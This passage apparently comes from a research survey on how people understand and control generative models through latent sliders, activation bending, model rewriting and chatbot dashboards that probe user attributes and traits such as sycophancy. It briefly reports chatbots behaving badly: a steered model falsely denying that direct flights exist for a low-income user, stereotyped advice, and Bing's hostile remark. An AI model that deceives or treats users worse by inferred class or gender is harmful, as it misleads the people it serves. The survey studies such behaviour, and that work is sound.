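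Ten students also used the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model while thinking aloud, and could type a label next to each control. All ten found the semi-supervised model easier to understand than the autoencoder. In the five-number version, four people independently labelled the semi-supervised model's buttons "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit", and several labelled the same slider as rotation or skew. For the autoencoder, about one person in five could label any given slider. The β-TCVAE came in between. Its labels included "thickness" but also "3-5-6", for a slider that turned one digit into another.

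Much of the semi-supervised model's advantage probably came from the digit buttons, which all ten participants mentioned. That control came from human labels, so the result supports Locatello and colleagues' advice to be open about the role of supervision. The β-TCVAE's lead over the plain autoencoder is better evidence that disentanglement methods help people when nobody supplies labels, but the lead is less certain because each model had 15 workers and scores varied widely.

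### How many sliders people can handle

The models in these experiments had at most ten latent numbers, and the pictures were tiny. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) moved the matching task to realistic faces from StyleGAN2. It kept the model fixed and varied the interface. The sliders came from GANSpace and had no labels.

The study tested sets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, each set in two designs. One design was a plain slider, and the other, the filmstrip, showed five small previews of the face along each slider and updated them all whenever any slider moved. Each of the 138 participants completed all 14 combinations. They were not shown a percentage for how closely the faces matched, because Ross and colleagues had reported that some people followed that number and ignored what the sliders did. Participants decided for themselves when the faces matched, and could skip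 a task.

More sliders made every measure worse. The researchers' statistical model estimated that each extra slider raised the number of actions by 19% and the number of switches between sliders by 27%, and added about 23 seconds. The finished faces were also further from the target. People found it harder to tell what each slider represented, which one to move next and how far to move it. (The 19% should not be compounded from one slider to ten, because the actual counts for plain sliders rose by a roughly constant number of actions per slider.)

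Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. That is a sensible starting point for unlabelled sliders, but the experiment changed more than the number of controls. Each added slider had its own random target, so participants had more differences to correct in the starting face. Later GANSpace sliders also tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to see. Everyone worked through the tasks in order from one slider to ten, so practice should have helped with the larger sets, though tiredness may have hurt. Ten clearly named sliders that each change one thing could be easier to use than five unlabelled sliders that each change several.

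With plain sliders, participants tended to try each one in turn from the top, and at first they often moved away from the target while learning what the sliders did. With previews, they no longer moved away from the target at the start, used the sliders in a more varied order and overshot less often. The number of actions stopped rising at about four sliders.

Even so, previews did not make people significantly faster, and they brought no clear overall gain in accuracy. Studying the pictures takes time, and the program needed 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update them. Previews also did not significantly change people's ratings of how well they could interpret the sliders. Among the 51 people who commented on interpretability, 37% said they preferred the filmstrip and 8% the plain slider. One of those who preferred the plain slider found the extra pictures distracting. The most common request for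 improvement, from 35% of those who answered, was for labels.

Dang and colleagues conclude that previews mainly gave people "interaction knowledge", meaning they learned how to use the sliders without necessarily being able to explain them. This is close to the functional mental model described by Kulesza and colleagues. That may be enough for someone using a tool to make faces, but an auditor who wants to know whether an age slider also changes apparent gender needs more than knowledge of how to use it.

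Newer work has taken up both the matching task and the filmstrip interface. *LatentGandr* (2026) describes a pilot study that compares a new way to explore latent space with the filmstrip baseline, measuring the number of actions, time and distance from the target. Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo (2025), in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI*, turn matching into an "Identikit Game", in which each row of a grid previews changes to one latent number and the user clicks from picture to picture towards a target. They demonstrate it on digits, clothes and medical images, but leave user interaction and its measurement to later work. Many slider papers still evaluate the model without testing whether people understand it. *CompSlider* (2025), for example, measures how precisely each slider controls its attribute and how well it preserves a face's identity.

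### A map that generates pictures

Users can also explore latent space by clicking on a map. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, tested a map designed to help people understand a separate image classifier. Users can click anywhere on it, including the gaps between data points. A variational autoencoder generates a picture for that location, and the classifier then labels it. Users can also choose two locations and move a slider between them to watch, say, a shirt turn into a dress and see where the classifier's label changes.

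Sixteen people with a computer science background used both this interactive map and a static one that showed only existing pictures. They worked with digits in one condition and clothes in the other. Sessions averaged 98 minutes.

The interactive map helped most when people had to explain how to change a picture so that the classifier would label it differently. Average scores were 90% with the interactive map and 63% with the static one. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is wide, from 4 to 52 percentage points, and the researchers note that the study was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. Scores did not differ significantly when people located the boundary between two classes or judged which classes were most alike. Average confidence was nearly the same, at 3.8 out of 5 for the interactive map and 3.9 for the static one.

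The two maps arranged the pictures by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating new pictures. The static map separated the classes more clearly, which probably explains why people who used it second were more confident about where the boundaries lay.

In the last task, participants ranked three regions by how much they would trust the classifier there: one with a single clear class, one where classes overlapped, and one with no data. Nine of the 16 ranked the empty region higher with the interactive map than with the static one, and four of them moved it above the region with a single clear class. The program had filled the empty region with generated pictures, which the classifier labelled confidently, and participants mistook this confidence for evidence that the classifier was reliable there.

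Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend labeling generated pictures and showing how far they are from real data. The variational autoencoder also only approximates the range of inputs the classifier might receive. If it draws sleeves badly, users may blame the classifier for the autoencoder's mistake. A slider that works directly on the generator being studied avoids this problem.

### Whether matching requires understanding

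Participants in Ross and colleagues' study often solved questions without understanding the sliders. When a model made no sense to them, they moved one slider until the percentage of agreement stopped rising, then went on to the next. One participant said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

Suppose a door generator has one slider for width and one for brightness. Both start at 0, and the target door has a width of 3 and a brightness of 1. The screen shows the sum of the squared differences between the current settings and the target's, which starts at 3² + 1² = 10. A participant can match the target without looking at the door by moving each slider in turn to the point where this number is lowest.

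| What slider 1 raises | What slider 2 raises | Error after 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Brightness | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Width and darkness equally | Width and brightness equally | 8 | 0 | – | – |
| Width | Width and brightness equally | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The sliders in the middle row are as entangled as those in the example for Locatello and colleagues' theorem, but the participant still finishes in two moves. Only the bottom pair takes more, because moving one slider partly undoes the change made with the other. A model with entangled but perpendicular sliders could therefore score well on completion. Real generators are less tidy, so following the number usually takes longer.

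Ross and colleagues give several reasons to think their scores still reflect understanding. People who said they understood a model often set each slider once, in the right direction, instead of repeatedly readjusting them all. Participants improved most consistently from earlier to later questions with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, while results with the autoencoders sometimes got worse. Different participants also gave matching labels to the same sliders.

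The researchers also considered whether some models were easier only because they could make fewer pictures, so people were more likely to hit the target by luck. The semi-supervised model reproduced digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE, which suggests that it could make a wider range of pictures, but people still did better with it. This is a good argument against luck as the whole explanation, but it does not show how much of a given score came from following the number. A simulated participant with no understanding could help measure that.

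### Large models and blind attempts

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for prompts, applying the matching idea to ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. An earlier project, *ArtWhisperer* (2023), measured how well people could steer two versions of Stable Diffusion towards a desired result.

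Vafa and colleagues divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

best imaginable result − user's result = (best imaginable − best the model can make) + (best the model can make − user's result)

If these results are worth 10, 8 and 5 points, the user loses 2 points to the model's limits and 3 to poor control. Taking the target from the model itself, as interactive reconstruction does, removes the model's limits from the comparison.

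The 277 participants had five attempts to reproduce each target by writing and revising a prompt. Other people judged 60% of the results unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress. Often the participant had described the target well but the model had not followed the description. In 54% of cases, raters thought the first prompt matched the target better than the picture it produced.

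For the blind comparison, a language model rewrote each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or any picture. With the same number of attempts as the participants, the best blind result achieved 52% of the improvement people made. With 20 attempts, it achieved 87%. About half of people's apparent learning could therefore come from having several tries and counting the best one.

Vafa and colleagues then had participants choose between pictures instead of rewriting prompts. After a first prompt, the program made two variations of the picture by slightly changing the random noise and the numbers that represent the prompt. The participant picked one or kept the current picture, and the program made two more. A version trained on simulated users also learned how large to make the changes at each stage.

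In a study with 500 people and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the trained version produced more than twice the average improvement of rewriting prompts. For ordinary pictures, the last image was closer to the target than the first in 74% of cases with the trained version and 55% with prompts. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because participants using it could keep a good picture, whereas every new prompt risked losing it.

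These participants gained control without any explanation of what had changed inside the model. They had no named sliders and only had to recognise which picture looked closer. Better matching is therefore weak evidence of understanding when people can choose between results. This method is also a demanding baseline for labelled controls, because two well-chosen alternatives may be more useful for making a picture than a slider that exposes the model's internal values.

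### Goals without a target and longer use

People who make pictures rarely have a target image to match. They may start with a vague idea, change it when something unexpected appears, and stop when they like the result. A slider with surprising effects lowers a participant's score in a matching task but might please an artist. Open-ended tasks are harder to score. Evirgen and Chen, for example, analysed the dog pictures from their GANravel studies less closely than the edited faces.

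Even when users have a target to match, the computer may measure similarity differently from how they judge it. Eight of the ten students who worked with digits complained that the percentage of agreement did not match how similar the pictures looked. Dang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people decide when they had finished, but each participant then used a different standard.

All these studies also took place in single sessions. Ross and colleagues' tasks usually took under 20 minutes and Dang and colleagues' about 45. A photographer who uses the same ten sliders every day might learn them well despite poor labels, or might learn a wrong rule that works only on familiar pictures. Researchers could find out by bringing people back after several weeks, giving them new pictures, and asking them to predict what each slider will do before they move it. Someone who can only follow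 a number or pick the better of two images would fail that test.

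## Tools that let artists work inside a model

Grabe and Zhu imagined a tool for artists, which they call hidden layer interaction, that would let users strengthen or weaken a generator's units through synthetic images of what the units respond to. They argue that this would be new because existing interfaces give users access only to a generative model's input or output layer.

GANPaint is a counterexample to part of this claim. Each brush stroke sets units in a middle layer, so users could already change a hidden layer. They couldn't see one, because the screen shows a button labelled "door" but no units. Grabe and Zhu are still right in their narrower complaint that users get no sense of how their changes affect the hidden layers.

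Grabe and Zhu did not build a system or run a study. Synthetic images may also be a poor way to show units, since they helped people only a little in predicting a unit's response in a test by Zimmermann and colleagues. An artist with a working control could at least correct a wrong impression of a unit by moving the control.

### Rewriting a generator's rules

One of the tools that Grabe and Zhu count as working at the output layer comes from Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. GANPaint changes one picture, whereas this tool changes the generator's weights, so the edit appears in every picture it makes afterwards. The user works in three steps:

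1. Copy: the user brushes over an object in a generated picture, such as a rider's helmet.
2. Paste: the user places it in another picture, for example on a horse's head.
3. Context: the user marks a few similar places, such as other horses' heads, where the change should also apply.

About eight seconds later, the generator puts hats on horses.

The method treats one layer as a memory that looks up values by their keys. A key is the list of activations that enters the layer at one position, and the value is the pattern that the layer produces from it. Horses' heads in different pictures have similar keys, so a new value for one head carries over to the others. For a layer that only multiplies keys by a table of weights, the program stores a new value for the key k like this:

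new weights = old weights + Λ × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The table C records how the numbers in the keys vary together across ordinary pictures, and Λ sets how much each output changes. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the direction that changes the values of other keys least.

Suppose each key has two numbers, and the layer has one output, which draws a hat. The key for a horse's head is (1, 0) and the key for a church tower is (0.6, 0.8). To get the output, the layer multiplies each number in the key by the matching weight and adds the results.

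| Added to the weights | Hat on a horse's head | Hat on a tower |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The key itself, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| The corrected direction, (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

Adding the key itself would also put a faint hat on every tower. The correction removes this side effect completely here because there are only two keys. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so the method can only keep side effects small. Real layers also contain other operations, so the program keeps the direction fixed and finds Λ by repeated small adjustments.

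When Bau and colleagues replaced the domes on churches with spires, 92% of dome pixels changed correctly, compared with 41% when they retrained all the generator's weights for the same edit. When they replaced domes with trees, only 49% of dome pixels changed correctly. They also removed the watermarks that a church generator had learned from stock photographs, and compared the result with that of switching off units. The table counts visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures.

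| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| One rewritten rule | 0 | 0 |

Setting 60 units to zero also began to alter the churches. But the rewriting method needed a clean example picture as a target, and that picture came from setting 30 units to zero.

Bau and colleagues designed the interface for novices, but the people in their user study only compared the realism of finished pictures.

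### Bending the activations

Experimental musicians rewire toys and synthesisers to get unexpected sounds, a practice called circuit bending. Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021), in *Network Bending*, apply the idea to generative models by inserting an extra step between two layers. The step treats each unit's activation map as a small greyscale picture and transforms it before the next layer uses it. The model's weights do not change, as the survey *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

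The table shows what some of the transformations do to one row of a map.

| Transformation | Row of activations |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| Ablation | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Multiplication by 5 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Shift to the right by one | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0 |
| Dilation by one | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 |

Artists can apply a transformation to a whole layer, to a random share of its units, or to a group of units whose maps have similar shapes. A small network compresses each unit's map to ten numbers, and a standard clustering program groups units with similar numbers. This sorts the 5,056 units of a StyleGAN2 face generator into 68 groups. The method needs no labels or segmentation network, so it also works for artists who train a generator on their own collection.

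The groups have no names, but some have clear effects. Setting one group to zero removed a face's eyes, and the later layers filled the gap with skin. Dilating another enlarged the nose. In a church generator, setting one group to zero did almost nothing, while multiplying it by five removed the trees and revealed the building behind them. Broad and colleagues conclude that ablation alone, the test used in GAN Dissection, can miss what units do. The criticism is fair, but multiplying by five may push activations far outside their normal range, so the result does not establish what the group does in an ordinary picture.

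Broad and colleagues also bent a sound generator trained on 3,461 music tracks. One group of its units controlled the sharp onsets of sounds. The researchers transformed a random quarter of the units in several layers to make many variations of a single drum break, from which a musician could pick the best.

Users of this version wrote their settings in a text file. Broad and colleagues left an interface and user studies for later, and their evidence that artists can use the method is artworks made with it. For example, the video *Disembodied Gaze* was made by switching off every group in one layer except the one that generates eyes, which leaves realistic eyes in a texture of skin and hair.

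### Replacing activation functions

Each unit in a GAN passes its weighted sum through a fixed activation function, such as the one that shrinks negative sums in Karras and colleagues' generator. Pavlov (2025), in *Controlling the image generation process with parametric activation functions*, built an interface in which users pick a layer, replace its function with an adjustable one and watch the picture change as they set the parameters. Three of the replacements are:

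ReLUN(x) = min(max(0, x), n)

ShiLU(x) = a × max(0, x) + b

SinLU(x) = (x + a × sin(bx)) × σ(x)

Here σ(x) is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The table shows how the functions change three weighted sums.

| Function | −1 | 0.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karras and colleagues' function | −0.2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| ReLUN, n = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ShiLU, a = 2, b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| SinLU, a = 2, b = 3 | −0.34 | 1.55 | 3.64 |

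In StyleGAN2, changing the layers that convert the latent vector altered the structure of the face, while changing the last layers of the generator mostly altered its colours. Small parameter changes had small effects, but large ones had unpredictable effects. The controls cannot isolate one property of the picture, so Pavlov describes the process as trial and error and recommends the controls for exploration rather than for reaching a chosen result. Pavlov suggests that non-experts could use the tool to learn what each part of a network does, but says a user study is needed to confirm this.

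### Bending diffusion models

ComfyUI is a free program in which users assemble an image generator from connected boxes, called nodes. *Explainability-in-Action* (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, 2025) added nodes for bending a diffusion model. The user can open the model as a nested list of layers, pick a layer, and rotate its activations, scale them or add noise to them at every denoising step. Another node displays the layer's activation maps, so the user can see what the change did inside the model. Other nodes alter the numbers that represent the prompt.

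This is similar to hidden layer interaction, but the user chooses from a list of technical layer names instead of pictured units. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier illustrate the plugin with their own pictures and report no tests with other artists.

Imke Grabe, who co-wrote the original proposal, later helped build *Patch Explorer* (Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025), a working tool that gives users control over attention heads. In many text-to-image models, cross-attention layers bring information from the prompt into each patch of the picture, and each layer has several heads that do this in parallel. A head is larger than a unit because it outputs a list of numbers at each patch.

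The interface shows a grid of patches for each head, coloured by activation. The user selects heads, paints over patches and chooses a range of denoising steps. They can then multiply the heads' output by a number or replace it with the output for a different prompt. With this tool, Grabe and colleagues found two heads in layer 9 that draw a unicorn's horn. Setting both to zero removed the horn, and strengthening them enlarged the horns of other animals too. Weakening a head in layer 8 turned Pegasus into an ordinary horse. The researchers found these examples themselves, and their project page does not mention a user study.

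Cole and Grierson (2026) had less success with precise control in *AttentionBender*. Their tool transforms the maps that record how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of a video. They made 4,560 videos from five prompts with the video model Wan. Shifting the maps for all the words moved the main subject in the same direction, but often smeared or broke it. Flipping them vertically did not turn a horse upside down, though in one case it made the horse's nose look like a hoof. Transforming the map for a single word, such as "horse", often changed almost nothing.

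The two results are compatible. Cole and Grierson suggest that other parts of the model also carry the meaning of "horse", so bending one word's map leaves most of that information in place. Grabe and colleagues changed everything that certain heads contributed, and worked with a different type of model.

The working tool closest to hidden layer interaction is a live version of AttentionBender. *Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2026) lets users change Wan's activations while a video plays at about 15 frames per second. Each of the model's 30 layers has almost 9,000 hidden units in its feedforward network. Users can amplify any range of these units or add noise to it, in chosen layers and denoising steps, and watch the units' activations on a live display. Tripling the activations of different ranges in the first ten layers gave the video different structures.

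Such experiments are harder to interpret because the program saves time by reusing stored activations from earlier frames, which can weaken or cancel a change. A user might conclude that a unit does nothing when the stored activations have hidden its effect. Clearing them solves this but limits how long the video stays coherent. Cole and colleagues plan to test the tool with working artists.

### A music generator with named controls

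In *Exploring XAI for the Arts* (2023), Bryan-Kinns, Banar and colleagues gave a music model a few controls with names that musicians know. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Their model is a variational autoencoder with a latent vector of 256 numbers, and it produces one bar of melody at a time. They trained it on 20,000 Irish folk tunes.

An extra penalty during training ties the first four of these numbers to rhythmic complexity, the range of pitches, the number of notes and the average jump between notes. For each pair of melodies, the penalty is

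(tanh(difference in the latent number) − sign of the difference in the attribute)²

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose melody A has eight notes and melody B has five, so the sign is +1. If A's latent number is 0.7 higher than B's, the penalty is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If it is 0.7 lower, the penalty is (−0.60 − 1)² = 2.57. Training therefore puts the melodies in the right order along each control, but does not fix how many notes a given movement adds.

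The interface has two square pads, each of which controls two attributes. As the user moves a dot, the new melody plays and appears beside the original. On a scale where 1 means a latent number predicts its attribute perfectly, the four controls scored between 0.80 and 0.99. The same four numbers in a model without the penalty scored almost zero, and changing them had no noticeable effect on the melody. The model reproduced melodies about as accurately with the penalty (99.68%) as without it (99.77%).

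The comparison favours the named controls, because any four of the 256 numbers in an ordinary model may have little effect. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the named controls with the four directions in which the latent vectors vary most. They also say that musicians still need to test the design, and that the names will not help people who don't know the musical terms.

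### Names or surprises

These tools reflect a disagreement about what artists need from a model's internals. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues want musicians to be able to predict what a control will do, so that they can correct the output and feel that the music is theirs. Musicians have no time to learn this by trial and error during a performance. *Exploring XAI for the Arts* also surveyed 87 papers on music systems and found that in 76 of them, people could not reliably tell how the system had responded to their input.

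Cole and Grierson, Pavlov, and Abuzuraiq and Pasquier expect artists to learn by working directly with unnamed parts of a model. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier compare this to a craft, and borrow the philosopher Donald Schön's term "reflection-in-action" for understanding that develops during the work. In this view, surprises are useful because a slider that only produces what the model already makes well offers little to an artist who wants a new style. Broad and colleagues want tools to have some predictable effects and some unpredictable ones, because that mix can reward long practice.

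Naming the controls may also narrow what people try. Cole and Grierson argue that prompt boxes limit artists to what the interface makes convenient, and a panel with four labelled sliders could do the same. None of these researchers tested this by giving artists the same controls with and without labels.

The best evidence that naming the controls helps users comes from tasks with a fixed target. When Dang and colleagues asked people to match target faces using unlabelled sliders, the most common request was for labels. This is weak evidence about what helps someone who has no target and is looking for ideas. Participants in the GANzilla study did well by choosing directions based on their visible effects, but none of them used the tool for an artistic project of their own.

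The most detailed evidence that artists learn about a model by handling it is Cole and Grierson's account of their own practice. They learned that blurring the attention maps smooths textures but keeps the composition, and used this to make a film kiss dissolve gradually into flat, anonymous figures. However, they had compared thousands of videos in a grid with the unaltered versions at the top, so their account is better evidence for systematic comparison than for playing with controls.

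Support for the idea among artists is also hard to judge. At a 2024 workshop on explainable AI for the arts, 39 researchers and practitioners helped develop the *XAIxArts Manifesto* (Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which calls for projects that use glitches to reveal how AI works. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on the subject and were not testing a tool. Several of the researchers behind the manifesto and the bending tools work at the University of the Arts London, so their agreement is not fully independent.

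One musician's experience suggests that named controls and surprises can work together. *An Autoethnographic Exploration of XAI in Algorithmic Composition* (Noel-Hirst and Bryan-Kinns, 2023) describes how Noel-Hirst used the folk-music model with a program that spreads beats as evenly as possible over a bar. The Irish tunes in the model's training data lacked such rhythms, and when Noel-Hirst fed it melodies based on them, it changed the melodies in ways that revealed this gap. Noel-Hirst also used the named dimensions to see how dense or complex the model rated each melody, and adjusted the rhythm program to match. The labels therefore helped control a different program, a use the model's designers had not planned for.

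## Showing chatbot users the model's internal state

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually see only one answer, and they cannot tell from it what the model would have written for someone else. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes an example from 2023, when Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. Portuguese speakers often have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT addressed Viégas as a man and suggested a suit, and it switched to feminine forms only when she mentioned a dress. In English, the same assumption could have shaped the advice without showing in the grammar.

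In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots need dashboards, as cars do. They proposed displaying two of the network's internal representations beside the conversation. The User Model represents the person using the chatbot, including attributes such as age and gender. The System Model represents the network's own behaviour, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact. The essay was openly speculative. Viégas and Wattenberg had run no user studies and had not found specific evidence of either model in a large system.

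They expected the main design problem to be choosing what to show. A chatbot for programmers might contain an accurate estimate of the user's skill, and showing it would reassure some people and insult others. They wanted any negative judgement of the user to stand out like a low-fuel light, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told someone, "You have not been a good user." They preferred plain dials, partly to remind users that the chatbot is a machine. They also thought unstable readings would be useful. If the estimate of the user's age kept switching between adult and child, the user would know to clarify their age.

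### Probes for age, gender, education and class

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a dashboard for the User Model, with Viégas and Wattenberg as advisers. It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

The dashboard gets its readings from probes. A probe is a small classifier that estimates one property from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained theirs as follows:

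1. Two language models wrote 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary user with a known attribute, such as "male".
2. A program ran each conversation through LLaMa2Chat, added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute), and saved the 5,120 activations of the last token at each layer.
3. For each category, such as "adolescent" or "older adult", training found the weights that best separated its conversations from the rest.

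The probe multiplies the activations x by the weights θ, entry by entry, adds the products, and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·θ))

TalkTuner steers the model by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the model's activations while the chatbot writes its answer. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, −0.5), and the probe's direction for "male" is given by its weights, (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which gives "male" a probability of 55%. Adding twice the direction changes the activations to (2.2, 1.1), which raises the weighted sum to 2.2 and the probability to 90%.

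Chen and colleagues found that the best direction for reading an attribute was not the best for changing it, so they trained a second set, called control probes, on the last token of the user's own message, without the added words. To test control, they wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each question, steering the model towards contrasting groups such as adolescents and older adults. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups, which guessing would get right half the time.

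| Test | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering with reading probes, success | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering with control probes, success | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The added words could have prompted the model to infer an attribute it would otherwise have ignored. This is less of a concern because the control probes read the attributes almost as well without those words. The steering results also show that the later layers use these directions. For example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights when the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status.

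The accuracy figures come from invented conversations, though. Language models wrote them under instructions to make each conversation reflect the user's gender, which invites stereotypes, so a probe trained on them may partly detect stereotypical conversation. Participants in a 2025 workshop that Weaver describes raised the same worry about probes. Chen and colleagues had to drop a non-binary category because the conversations and the probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

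### What 19 people did with TalkTuner

The dashboard sits to the left of an ordinary chat window. Every attribute starts as "unknown". As the conversation continues, the dashboard shows the most likely category for each attribute and the probe's confidence as a percentage. The user can open a menu to see the other categories, or pin a category fully on or off and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people each used a plain chatbot, one with the readings, and one with the readings and controls. They asked each version for advice on a different task (a party outfit, a travel itinerary or an exercise plan) and thought aloud as they worked. Most were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before.

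After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time. A dashboard that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right more often, at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 64, and 11 were women. Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had such a model of them or that it was so accurate.

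Averaged over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One woman said she was a little offended at not being understood.

A reading that is wrong about the user can still match how the chatbot is treating them. One man found that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses, and Chen and colleagues saw this kind of case several times. For a display of the model's internal state, matching the chatbot's behaviour is a more important test than being correct about the user, and the 78% figure does not measure it.

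The controls let participants find biases that the researchers had not looked for. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day itinerary. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One of them asked why the chatbot had not recommended hiking when she said she was a girl. Nearly half of the participants noticed biased responses.

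These discoveries are useful leads for an auditor, but they do not prove gender alone caused each difference. The steering method assumes the model represents the four attributes independently. If the directions for gender and education overlap, pinning "male" could also change the inferred education, much as Shen and colleagues' glasses slider changed apparent gender. An auditor would need to repeat each comparison on many questions and check the other three readings each time.

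Participants strongly wanted to see the User Model (6.11 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.00), although five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them. Seven worried about privacy, for instance that companies might use the inferences for advertising. One participant said that if the model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Correcting an inference can also be unpleasant. A participant pointed out that a poor person might not want to set their own status to "low".

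Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had inferred their attributes. That is a risky basis for trust, because a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them bad advice. Trust also fell when participants discovered stereotyped answers, which is a more reasonable basis for judging the chatbot. The study did not test whether participants became better at predicting what the chatbot would write.

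### From contrasting prompts to a trait score

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab built displays for the System Model and did test prediction. They began with Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, which measures traits such as empathy and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Instead of training a classifier, they found a direction for each trait by subtracting one average from another:

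1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chatbot gets before a conversation starts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite.
2. It also writes 40 questions that should bring out the trait. One asks how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. The chatbot answers every question under all ten prompts, which gives 400 answers.
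4. Another language model rates how strongly each answer expresses the trait, and the program discards answers that do not fit their prompt.
5. The program averages the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then over all the answers of each kind.
6. It subtracts the average for the opposite from the average for the trait. The result is the trait vector v.

To score the chatbot's current state, the program takes the activations a of the last token before the chatbot replies and measures how far they extend along the vector:

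s = a·v / ‖v‖²

Here a·v is the sum of the products, entry by entry, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v's entries.

Suppose a chatbot has only two activations, which average (5, 3) in empathetic answers and (1, 0) in unempathetic ones. The trait vector v is the difference, (4, 3), so ‖v‖² = 16 + 9 = 25.

| State of the chatbot | Activations | a·v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average empathetic answer | (5, 3) | 29 | 1.16 |
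| Average unempathetic answer | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.16 |
| Before its first reply | (3, 1) | 15 | 0.60 |
| Before a later reply | (−2, 1) | −5 | −0.20 |

Dividing by ‖v‖² makes the trait vector the unit of measurement, so the two averages are always exactly 1 apart. The position of zero is more arbitrary. Halfway between the two averages is 0.66 in this example, so the state before the first reply is slightly closer to unempathetic. But the interface labels every positive score "empathetic" and every negative score "unempathetic", so it would label even the average unempathetic answer mildly empathetic. In another model, the error could go the other way.

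The program then rescales the scores to a range from −1 to 1. It divides positive scores by the highest score that extreme test prompts produced, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. This makes traits easier to compare without moving zero.

### Predicting the character of a chatbot

In their first study, Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Participants predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out eight pairs of opposite traits, such as honest and sycophantic. About half then saw their prompt's scores in a sunburst, a circular chart whose wedges extend further for stronger traits. The others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise the prompt as they went.

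Participants made their predictions before seeing the chart, so the predictions show how well people judge a chatbot's traits without it. They misjudged 11 of the 16 traits, not counting "toxic", which never registered in the scores. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Their largest error was to greatly underestimate "serious".

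Participants were better at judging which prompts would score higher. Their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy). The errors therefore concerned the level of a trait, which is hard to compare between a person's rating and a rescaled projection. If someone rates empathy 8 out of 10 and the program's score is 0.5, the mismatch may come from different estimates of the chatbot's empathy or just from differences in how the two scales are used. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to the scores' scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme.

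The quality of the scores also varied by trait. The researchers had a language model write prompts that asked for each trait at five levels, then checked how closely the scores followed those levels. R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight line accounts for, was 0.90 for the best trait but only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

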